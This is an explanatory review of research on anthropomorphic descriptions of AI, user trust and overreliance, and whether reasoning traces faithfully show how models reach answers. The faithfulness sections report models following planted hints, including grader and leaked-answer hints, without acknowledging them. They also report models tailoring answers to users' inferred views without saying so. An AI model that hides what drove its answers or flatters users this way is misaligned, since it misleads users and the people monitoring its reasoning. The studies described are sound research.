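# How describing AI models as thinking affects user trust and overreliance

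## What does it mean to say a model thinks, and how is overreliance measured?

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) often present their systems as thinking, most plainly in chatbots. When a user asks, for instance, whether two common medicines are safe to take together, the word "Thinking" appears on the screen, perhaps with an animation or a count of seconds. A panel of text opens underneath, in which possibilities are raised and dropped, and then the answer appears. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, test whether such words and displays change what users believe about a system and what they do with its answers, especially the wrong ones.

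### What the word "thinking" stands for

The software behind such a screen is a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the function again, hundreds or thousands of times, until the reply is complete. A reasoning model is a language model trained to generate intermediate text before the final answer. Developers typically give it problems whose answers a computer can check, then adjust the function to make the kind of intermediate text that led to correct answers more probable.

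That intermediate text is the reasoning trace, which researchers also call a chain of thought or intermediate tokens. The model generates it token by token, as it does the answer. The trace helps because each new token depends on the text so far, so a partial sum written there is available to the next step of the calculation. A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, is a justification that a system generates after the answer, in a separate process. Many products don't show the trace, but a reasoning summary, which is a shorter text that the system derives from it. The summary can differ from the trace, and the trace may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what actually determined the answer.

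The label "Thinking" can be read in three ways. It can be a status message, like "Loading" on a web page, meaning that the model is still producing its trace and has not yet answered. It can also be a convenient shorthand. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, as when a chess player supposes that a program wants to save its queen. And some people will read the label as a literal claim that the system has the capacity that "thinking" refers to in humans. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, distinguishes "as-if" descriptions from stronger attributions such as understanding or consciousness, and argues that researchers must examine the evidence for each capacity separately.

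Researchers can run experiments on trust before examining whether a model's process counts as thinking. A display that calls the process thinking could lead users to accept wrong answers, or do no harm, whether or not the description is accurate.

### Description and design

Anthropomorphic language attributes human capacities, such as thinking, knowing or deciding, to a system. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes description from design. Description is what people write or say about a system, for example in a newspaper report, a politician's speech or the copy on a product page. Design is what the makers build into the system, including the way it speaks.

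A product page that says a model "thinks before it answers" is an example of description. Almost everything on the chatbot's screen is design, and an experimenter can vary its parts one at a time. The system may refer to itself as "I". The interface may signal that work is going on through a label, an animation, a timer or a panel of text; any such element is a thinking display. The content of the panel may be sound, muddled or mistaken. A study that adds a panel of first-person reasoning under the heading "Thinking" changes all of these together, so no one can tell afterwards which of them affected users. The label is also language about the system, but it counts as design because users see it while using the product rather than in a text about the product.

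Inie and colleagues divide the language used to describe AI systems into four classes. The table lists their example words beside sentences about a fictitious budgeting app.

| Class | Example words from Inie and colleagues | Anthropomorphic sentence | Plainer sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognizer | know, believe, decide | The app knows that you overspend on Fridays. | The app's records show higher spending on Fridays. |
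| Agency | collect, monitor, choose | The app chooses which bills to pay first. | The app sorts unpaid bills by due date. |
| Biological metaphor | neural nets, neurons, synapses | The app's neural net runs on your past spending. | The app fits a statistical model to your past spending. |
| Communicator | ask, tell | Ask the app and it will tell you what you can afford. | Enter an amount and the app displays the balance that would remain. |

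The classes overlap. A computer that "decides" is both a cognizer and an agent, and one that "sees" combines a biological metaphor with a claim about cognition. To rely less on intuition in the sorting, Inie and colleagues looked words up in FrameNet, a database that records which roles the participants in a sentence play. "Imagine", for example, requires a participant in the role of Cognizer, so saying that a computer imagines something puts the computer in that role. Grammar may also encourage anthropomorphism. Freire and colleagues give the example "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", where the verb puts the product in the place of an intentional speaker, but they don't treat grammar as a proper cause of anthropomorphism.

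Critics of describing AI models as thinking expect it to lead to misplaced trust and then overreliance. They also expect readers to assume abilities beyond those described. For example, a reader who hears that a system "understands" medical images may assume that it is equally good at weighing the ethics of a treatment, which nobody has shown. Another concern is that people may blame a system when something goes wrong if it is said to "decide". These predictions need testing. Inie and colleagues found no overall effect of such descriptions on which of two products people said they would trust.

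### From ELIZA to computers as social partners

In the 1960s, conversation alone, without any label, was enough to give the impression of a mind. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that searched each typed sentence for keywords and used a fixed template to rearrange its parts around a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program kept whatever words came between "you" and "me" and printed "What makes you think I hate you". Weizenbaum had the program imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem ignorant. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the question has a purpose. He gave the same reason in a later interview, reproduced in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), saying that ignorance would not destroy the illusion of understanding in this setting. In 1966 he wrote that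 speakers defend their sense of being understood by crediting the other party with "background knowledge, insights and reasoning ability", all of which the speakers supply themselves. Researchers now call this the ELIZA effect. Freire and colleagues expect fluent language models to strengthen it, and they doubt that knowing one is talking to a machine gives much protection.

Ten years after ELIZA, the computer scientist Drew McDermott made a related complaint about programmers who label parts of a program with words such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) called these labels "wishful mnemonics" and argued that a researcher who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He suggested renaming the loop "G0034" to see whether anyone still believed that it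 understood, a remedy which the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extended the complaint to benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, which are named after human skills and so lead to headlines claiming that computers read better than people. McDermott's remedy also outlines a controlled experiment, in which researchers change only the program's name and observe how people respond.

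In the 1990s the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues reported that people applied social habits such as politeness to ordinary desktop computers. Inie and colleagues find the same clear tendency across later research on devices, strongest for robots and other assistants with a body. In one experiment they cite, children aged seven to nine tended to repeat a wrong answer to a simple visual task after a group of robots had all given it.

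### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help the user reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is acting on the system's output, such as by accepting an answer or changing a decision to match it. Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting correct output.

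*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a decision-maker follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human one. The definition excludes cases where the two agree. If a doctor has already settled on bronchitis and the software then outputs bronchitis, her final diagnosis doesn't show whether she relied on it.

Researchers do not all impose that condition, so two studies can report "overreliance" and count different events. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when they should. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, which counts any wrong final decision that matches wrong advice as overreliance. Another ten looked at how the user's own first decision changed, and two examined whether the technology's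 influence had helped or harmed. If a user picks the wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it, that is overreliance under the traditional view but not under the view based on changed decisions, because the user's answer stayed the same.

In the same review, 20 of the 22 experiments had participants decide before seeing the advice and again afterward. This design shows when participants disagree with the advice, but it differs considerably from ordinary use, where people often ask a chatbot a question because they have no answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's. Twenty of the studies recruited laypeople or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

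Raees and Papangelis argue that a trust score cannot replace a measure of appropriate reliance. People may trust a system that merely agrees with them, or have to use one they distrust. Two recent experiments seem at first to disagree on how closely trust and reliance are related.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had each participant work through 30 problems. For each problem, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's prediction and confidence score, made a final choice, learned the correct answer, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered school science questions in two settings, one with an assistant whose stated confidence matched its accuracy and one with an overconfident assistant. In a third setting, doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. When their first choice differed from the AI's, participants switched to the AI's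 answer more often if their trust score from the previous problem was higher. The correlation between trust score and switching rate ranged from 0.796 to 0.949 across the three settings, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

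Those correlations are high partly because Srinivasan and Thomason averaged the data before correlating it. They pooled all participants' choices in a setting, sorted them into bins by trust score, and correlated the scores with the average switch rate in each bin. An eleven-point scale gives at most eleven bins, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual choices. The correlation between bins can therefore be 0.9 even if the link between one person's trust and their next decision is much weaker. Pooling also means that habitually distrustful people can fill the low bins, so part of the pattern may come from differences between kinds of people. This part of the study also didn't manipulate trust, so it doesn't show what would happen if a display raised it.

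A later experiment in *Adjust for Trust* came closer to that question. On the science task with the well-calibrated assistant, some participants saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the recommendation whenever their trust fell below 5, although no extra computation took place. Srinivasan and Thomason hoped the message would make distrustful users less likely to dismiss correct advice, but it neither reduced inappropriate reliance nor improved final decisions. Overreliance did fall when users whose trust was above 8 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the recommendation, which gave them time to consider it. With about 30 participants per condition, the null result for the message is not strong evidence that it has no effect.

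The other experiment did lower trust, but reliance barely changed. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that breaks a language model's answer into separate claims and marks which of them the source papers support and what the answer leaves out. Twenty-six NASA researchers each edited two model-generated drafts of about 300 words, one with the new interface and one with ordinary source citations. Average trust in the model, on a seven-point scale, was 4.22 with the citations and 3.68 with the new interface (p = 0.015). Reliance was 0.73 with the citations and 0.75 with the new interface, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.313).

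In this study, "reliance" means how little a participant changed the draft. Martin-Boyle and colleagues counted the word-level insertions, deletions and substitutions between the draft and the edited version, divided by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from 1, so a participant who edited nothing scored 1. The score does not measure overreliance, because it does not account for whether the unedited sentences were wrong. Participants also may not have edited the parts they doubted because they lacked time. They were advised to spend about twenty minutes on each task, the system was slow, and one wrote that they had depended on the AI more because time was short. The study had 26 participants, too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

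The two sets of results are compatible. With the ordinary citations, participants who trusted the model more edited less (a correlation of 0.57), which is the kind of association Srinivasan and Thomason found. With the new interface, the correlation was 0.06. So even when trust and reliance are associated on one interface, a new interface that changes trust may not change reliance. An experiment on thinking displays that collects only questionnaires therefore does not show whether anyone accepted more wrong answers.

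### Discrimination and acceptance bias

Even a direct count of accepted answers can mislead, because a user may accept more wrong answers for two separate reasons. The user may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, measures these two changes separately.

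The method starts with H, the share of right answers that the user accepts, and F, the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. F is the rate of overreliance, and 1 − H is the rate of underreliance. Suppose that right answers seem somewhat more convincing to the user on average than wrong ones, and that how convincing each kind seems is normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The user accepts any answer that is more convincing than some personal threshold. Discrimination (d') is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Acceptance bias (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages.

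To recover both numbers from the two shares, one needs the function z, which turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of one half gives z = 0, a share of 0.60 gives 0.25, and a share of 0.40 gives −0.25. Under the assumptions above, z(H) equals d'/2 − c and z(F) equals −d'/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves d', and adding the two leaves −2c:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

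c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A d' of zero means the user accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. The value of c is negative when the user has a low threshold and generally tends to accept answers, and positive when the user generally tends to reject them.

Here is an invented example with three displays.

| Display | H (right answers accepted) | F (wrong answers accepted) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
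| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.00 |

Users of display B accept 50% of the wrong answers, compared with 40% for users of display A, so B produces more overreliance. Users of both displays are practically equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but users of B have a lower threshold for accepting an answer, so they accept more of both kinds. Display C helps users tell the two apart. A researcher who counted only how often users agreed with the system would miss this improvement, because if half of the answers are right, users of A and users of C both accept exactly 50% of them.

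Whether B harms its users depends on how often the system is right. If 80 out of 100 answers are right, users of A handle 60 correctly, accepting 48 right answers and rejecting 12 wrong ones, while users of B handle 66 correctly. If only 20 are right, users of A still handle 60 correctly, but users of B handle 54. These totals treat all errors as equally serious. Accepting one wrong answer about two medicines may do more harm than rejecting many right answers, in which case a lower threshold for accepting answers leaves users worse off even when the system is accurate.

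In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied these formulas to ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. They counted only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first. People took the AI's advice in 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Treating these averages as H = 0.34 and F = 0.20 gives a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which indicate weak discrimination and a marked tendency to reject advice. Overall, people underrelied on the AI. Part of this result comes from how reliance was measured. In many of these datasets people had committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and the rates exclude cases in which the person agreed with the AI from the start, including those where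 both were wrong. A chatbot user with no prior opinion might well be biased toward accepting advice.

The measures d' and c also mean different things in different studies. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no AI help, some received recommendations from a system that was right 70% of the time, and one group received tools for weighing the evidence but no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor discrimination (d') differed between the groups. The threshold (c) was lower in the groups that saw recommendations than in the group without help, by 0.19 to 0.34 depending on the version, while the group with only tools did not differ reliably from the group without help. A hit in this study is a correctly spotted theme, so the lower threshold means that people needed less evidence to say a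 theme was present. It does not directly show how readily they accepted the AI's advice.

Both measures require enough wrong answers and both shares, H and F. A participant who sees five wrong answers can only have an F of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, and z is infinite at exactly 0 or 1, so analysts have to apply a correction or pool participants. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 of the 22 experiments reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance. When an experiment reports only F, a rise from 0.40 to 0.50 could come from display B, whose users accept more of everything, or from a display that leaves H at 0.60 and halves discrimination to 0.25.

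## Does a displayed reasoning trace show how the model reached its answer?

A chatbot might display a reasoning trace that describes how the body breaks down each of two medicines, compares the doses and concludes that the combination is safe. A user who accepts the answer because these steps look sensible is assuming that the steps led to the answer. Researchers can test that assumption by altering the question or the trace, running the model again and seeing what changes.

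It is easy to confuse the claims that writing a reasoning trace improves the answer, that the trace accurately shows how the model reached it, and that the model thinks. Any of these could be true without the others. Humming may help someone make fewer mistakes in arithmetic, but it doesn't record the steps they took. A person can also think hard about a decision and then give a mistaken account of why they made it.

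In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) object to treating the text a model writes before its answer as showing how the model works. They accept, as almost everyone does, that training models to write this text first improves their answers in many domains.

### What users see in 2026

Most users of the best-known products never see a raw trace. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold the traces of their production models, citing proprietary concerns.

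Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for companies that build software on its Claude models, states that the reasoning text that customers receive is always a summary and that no setting returns the raw trace. The page describes Claude as working through a problem "in its own words", but a different model writes the summary. Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models return the summary by default. The newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, return an empty field unless the developer requests a summary.

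OpenAI's service for developers also leaves out the summary unless they ask for it, according to documentation quoted by a user in the forum thread *Why Does Reasoning Summaries Do This?* In another thread, *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a user complained that summaries had vanished from OpenAI's coding tool Codex in July 2026, although the developer service still supplied them.

Raw traces are available from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. One such model, DeepSeek-R1, outputs its whole trace, which often runs to pages even for a simple problem. The blog post *what is reasoning* describes such traces as long and confusing, and gives this as a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see.

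Most of the tests below use raw traces from open-weight models, so they don't directly measure what a user of ChatGPT or Claude reads. Summarizing a trace can remove more information, and it can hardly restore what the trace left out.

### How a faithfulness test works

The most common test plants a hint in a question and checks whether the trace mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions, and the procedure has four steps:

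1. Run the model on the plain question and record its answer, say B.
2. Run it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option, say D. The hint might be that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. If the answer moves from B to D, count the hint as having influenced it. Discard every case in which the answer didn't move to D.
4. Read the trace from the second run and check whether it acknowledges the hint.

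The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced cases whose trace acknowledges the hint. Step 3 discards cases the hint did not influence, so the rate covers only cases with an influence to acknowledge.

Chen, Benton and colleagues introduced this set of hints in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). According to Young, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young found higher rates, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with 69.7% across all 10,276 cases where a hint influenced the answer. Larger models were not reliably more faithful than smaller ones.

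These percentages depend heavily on how the test is run. Both studies included DeepSeek-R1, for which Young's rate was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed since the earlier study, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. The judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to decide whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. Young also scored the cases with a looser method, which counted any trace containing certain phrases as acknowledging the hint and had a panel of three other models judge the rest.

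| What the hint said | Faithful by the Sonnet judge | Faithful by the looser method |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself gave this answer earlier | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The row for the professor shows why the two methods differ so much. Almost every trace mentioned the professor, but the judge found that only about half treated his opinion as a reason for the answer. In the other half, a reader could see the professor mentioned and still think the answer rested on the chemistry or the law. The two hints with the lowest rates from the judge also most resemble ordinary conversation. Few people give a chatbot a stolen answer key, but many mention what their doctor thinks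 or return to a question it has already answered.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested newer models with more everyday hints. The questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, had no single right answer. Each came with material that revealed the user's own leanings, either in a plain summary or in raw emails, notes or browsing history from which the model had to infer them. For answers that agreed with the user, Gema and colleagues checked whether the trace stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, stated this less often when they had to infer the preference.

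They also stated it less often when the material came from a software tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Gema and colleagues' standard is stricter than Young's, since a trace that mentions the user's view and then argues for it fails unless it also states the intention to tailor. Some answers may also have agreed with the user without any influence from the material, leaving no tailoring to report. Gema and colleagues reduced that problem by using only cases where the same model took no firm position without the material. A second judge gave every model a higher rate but confirmed both patterns.

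### Does leaving out a hint make a trace unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests wrongly count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model computes its answer through a huge number of simultaneous operations, and any account in sentences has to leave most of them out. On this view, a trace that omits the professor may still correctly describe some of what determined the answer.

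They first repeated the hint test on three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the traces failed. Then they replaced each failed trace with three dots and had the model answer again. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. Where the answer changed, the trace had contributed to the original answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

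In another experiment, Zaman and Srivastava sampled many replies to each question instead of one. They reasoned that if a trace omits the hint only for brevity, some of the other traces should mention it. For one model given the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 replies mentioned it was close to 90%. For the other two models, the chance stayed below 50%. When the hints were data tags or marked options, extra replies made little difference.

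Their argument shows that a trace that omits the hint isn't necessarily a fabrication, but this is less reassuring for someone reading a single trace. If each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, but a user who sees only one trace has an 87% chance of finding no mention of it. A patient who adds that her doctor approves of the combination, and gets back a page of pharmacology, needs to know whether the doctor's approval changed the answer. If the trace leaves that out, she can't learn it from the trace, whether the trace is incomplete or unfaithful.

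Traces do contain information that the answers lack. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, looked for hint-related words in 10,506 replies in which models had followed a hint. The words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of replies, in both trace and answer in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case, with such words in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. The word lists included everyday terms such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which a trace of several thousand words could easily contain for other reasons, so the share of traces that actually acknowledge the hint is probably lower. But the difference between traces and answers is large, and users who see only the answer miss that information.

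### Steps that come after the answer is settled

Other experiments examine a model's internal activity while it writes. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B using probes, small statistical models that predict the large model's final answer from its internal activity at a given moment. On easy questions that mainly require recall, the probes could identify the final answer long before a reader could have done so from the text. The model continued to write about different options in its trace after the answer was practically fixed. Stopping it at that point shortened its output by up to 80% with similar accuracy.

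On difficult science questions that require several steps, the model settled on its answer more gradually, and early stopping saved at most 30%. Boppana and colleagues describe this as genuine reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar structure in several families of models. The probability of the final answer typically jumped to a high level in a single step, well before the trace ended, and stayed there.

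The same model can produce a trace that affects its answer to one question, then a trace whose second half has no effect on its answer to the next. Readers can't tell these traces apart by their writing style. A user who asks a simple factual question and sees doubts and double checks in the trace may think the model is being careful, when it would have given the same answer without them.

### The case against calling it thinking

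Kambhampati and colleagues go further than the hint tests. They note that training rewards correct final answers and typically doesn't check the trace, so its steps need not be valid. The trace reads like a person's scratch work, with its "hmm" and "wait a minute", because the model learned from text that people wrote. They argue that labels such as "thinking" imply that the model also reasons like a person, and that users then trust answers they can't check.

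The logic of a trace in ordinary prose is hard to check, so the group studied traces that a program could check. They trained models to find paths through mazes, using records of A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps one list of places to explore and another of places already explored. The trained models wrote similar records before giving a path, and a program checked whether each line of the record was a legal step of the algorithm and whether the path was correct. The validity of the record was only loosely related to the correctness of the path, especially on mazes unlike those in the training data.

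Next, Kambhampati and colleagues trained models on problems paired with records from different mazes. These models found correct paths about as often as models trained on matching records, or more often. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed matching and swapped records. Further training that rewarded correct paths raised accuracy again, but the records the models produced remained almost entirely invalid. The researchers suggest that the models benefit from a consistent pattern in the training text, regardless of its meaning.

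They report a similar result for Llama and Qwen language models, which they trained to answer questions using smaller sub-questions. Training on correct answers gave better results when the accompanying traces were incorrect than when they were correct. Trace length was also a poor guide to the effort a problem required. A model trained on complicated mazes often produced extremely long traces when the start and goal lay in an open space with no walls, a problem that A* solves with very little computation.

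The group tentatively proposes describing a trace as text the model adds to its own prompt, rather than as "thinking". For a given question, some additional text may make a correct answer more likely, and training teaches the model to generate it. The text doesn't have to make sense to a person to have this effect.

The maze experiments show that a trace can help without being valid, but validity is different from faithfulness. A trace full of mistakes could accurately record a faulty process, and a model could write a flawless proof after taking its answer from a hint. Models trained on maze records also differ greatly from a chatbot explaining drug interactions in English. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that readable passages in a trace may correspond to reasoning, but only by accident, so they say users shouldn't rely on them.

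The "aha moment" now looks like a weaker example for Kambhampati and colleagues than their others. DeepSeek's developers had drawn attention to such a moment in a trace of R1, where the text announced a sudden realization. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the model has no inner state that could suddenly change, since its next step differs from the previous one only by the added word. Boppana and colleagues, however, did find large internal shifts. "Aha" moments and changes of direction appeared almost exclusively in replies during which the answer that probes predicted from the model's internal activations shifted considerably. This correlation is at the level of whole replies, so it does not show that the word "aha" marks the moment of the shift, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that such phrases are purely decorative.

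### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

Even a faithful trace informs users only if they can follow which steps led to which. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this with 80 people who had at least a bachelor's degree. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 solving school arithmetic problems that any participant could have solved.

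To find out which sentences influenced a later one, Levy and colleagues deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept the others, and had the model write the later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Participants then saw a later sentence and four earlier ones, and tried to pick the only one of the four that had influenced it. They also saw what the model wrote without that sentence.

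Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. None of them reached 50%. Technical training, frequent use of AI and time spent on a question made no detectable difference. On half of the 50 questions, most participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. Accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% for Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing.

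One item shows what went wrong. In a problem about a runner who does several 60-metre sprints, the later sentence in the trace was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although a reader would naturally pick the one that gives the distance. Deleting the filler sentence changed the text that followed, whereas deleting the sentence with the distance made no difference, presumably because the problem also states the distance.

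This example also reveals a limit of the test. It measures what determines the next sentence, which is not always what supports the conclusion. A participant who looked for the sentence that justified "60 meters" was answering a reasonable question, but not the one Levy and colleagues had asked. The study therefore shows that readers who try to infer how the model got from one line to the next will usually be wrong, even for arithmetic they understand, but it doesn't show that people misjudge whether an argument is sound.

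### Is it accurate to say that a model thinks?

When Wei and colleagues popularized the "chain of thought" method in 2022, they wrote that they left open whether the network is actually "reasoning", but this caveat was soon dropped. The critical essay *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) points out that their own title nonetheless included the phrase "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". A caveat in the text can do little to inform readers who see only the title or users who see only a label.

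Yet there is a serious case for using the word. Philosophers who follow Dennett hold that, roughly, a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict what it will do by attributing them to it. A programmer who supposes that a coding model "has noticed the expired password and wants to replace it" can predict which file it will edit next, which she could not do in practice from the billions of numbers inside the network. If such descriptions reliably predict what the model does, these philosophers see no further fact that would make them false.

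A reasoning trace is part of the model's calculation rather than a commentary on it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers describes chain-of-thought models as doing something "at least analogous" to human thinking out loud, in which the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. The probe experiments are consistent with this for difficult questions, where the answer forms as the model writes the trace. But Chalmers also notes evidence that traces often contain false claims about why a model gave its answer.

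Critics reply that the word "reasoning" implies too much. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) compares standard definitions of reasoning with the next-token probabilities that the models compute, and concludes that the definitions don't fit. A defender can answer that both descriptions could be true at different levels, just as a neuroscientist can describe a person's brain as cells exchanging signals without denying that the person is thinking. So the objection depends on whether "reasoning" refers to a particular kind of mechanism or to a pattern of behavior that different mechanisms could produce.

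The maze results are a more direct challenge, because Dennett's own standard is whether a mental description predicts behavior. Someone who believes that a model "knows how to find its way through mazes" will predict that it can cross an open space with no walls. Kambhampati and colleagues trained a model on complicated mazes, and it failed to do this. Mental descriptions of people usually remain accurate when a task becomes easier, and a description that doesn't is a poor basis for trusting the system on a new problem.

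The computer scientist Murray Shanahan takes a position between the two camps. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he calls it harmless to say that a watch doesn't realize the clocks have changed, because nobody takes the remark seriously enough to ask the watch to do better next time. He doesn't rule out that such a description could be literally true of a system built on a language model. But describing a chatbot this way is harder to call harmless by his test, because people do ask chatbots to try harder. Since the request sometimes works, they have less reason than watch owners to remember that the word is shorthand. In a footnote to *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan mentions another fairly safe way to use mental words, which is to treat the model as playing the role of someone who thinks.

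Philosophers who believe models might literally think disagree about what kind of thinking it would be. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reject an argument, based on the link between thinking and rationality, that language models don't think. But they hold that if models do think, they probably do so only by association. In associative thinking, one idea calls up another, as "salt" calls up "pepper", without being a reason for it. If they are right, the label "Thinking" could be accurate while the text under it still misleads readers, because each sentence appears to be a reason for the next.

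## Do people trust a system more when a text describes it as thinking?

Researchers study what people infer from a description by writing different texts about the same AI system and comparing readers' responses. In the two largest experiments of this kind, with about 1,700 readers in total, replacing words such as "think" and "decide" with plainer ones made almost no difference. Researchers changed opinions more easily by presenting a chatbot as a toddler, a companion or a manipulator, but people did not always trust the chatbot more when the description was more human.

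### Two pitches for every product

Inie and colleagues invented 16 products and arranged them in eight pairs of similar products, such as two drones. For each product they wrote two pitches of fewer than 80 words, one with anthropomorphic language and one without. All 954 participants saw all eight pairs. In each pair, one product, chosen at random, appeared with its anthropomorphic pitch and the other with its plain one. Participants had to choose the product they would be more likely to trust as users, or the one that would give its users better output. About a third answered both questions.

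Because the pitches were assigned at random, the products people liked better appeared with each version about equally often, so any overall preference for one version had to come from the wording. Participants showed almost no such preference. On the question about personal trust, they chose the anthropomorphic pitch 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times (51% to 49%). On the question about output, the counts were 2,529 and 2,439. Neither split differs reliably from an even one, and with nearly 5,000 choices per question, even a 55% preference would have been obvious.

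In the first of two studies, pitches that presented software as a cognizer, something that knows or believes, won 56.5% of the choices about personal trust, which seemed to support the critics. But each pair of products used only one of the four classes of anthropomorphic language, and only the recommender systems and personal assistants had the cognizer wording, so either the verbs or the products could have been responsible. For the second study, Inie and colleagues rewrote the pitches so that every pair used a different class of language than in the first. Their counts give these shares of personal-trust choices for the anthropomorphic pitch.

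| Products | Wording in the first study | Share | Wording in the second study | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems, personal assistants | Cognizer | 56.5% | Agency | 55.0% |
| Autonomous vehicles, drones | Agency | 47.3% | Biological metaphor | 49.2% |
| Legal advice, health diagnosis | Biological metaphor | 47.6% | Communicator | 51.1% |
| Tutors, shopping assistants | Communicator | 51.6% | Cognizer | 49.8% |

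Preferences followed the product rather than the wording. Recommender systems and personal assistants did about as well when described with agency wording as with cognizer wording (words like "know"). Tutors and shopping assistants gained nothing from cognizer wording, although their share should have gone up if such wording built trust regardless of the product.

The swap doesn't settle the matter completely. Cognizer and agency wording overlap, so perhaps both suit a personal assistant and neither suits a shopping app. The preference for the recommenders and assistants may also be partly chance, since a study that runs dozens of tests will produce some significant results that way. In the second study, the preference appeared only for personal trust, and the people who answered the question about output split almost exactly in half over the same products.

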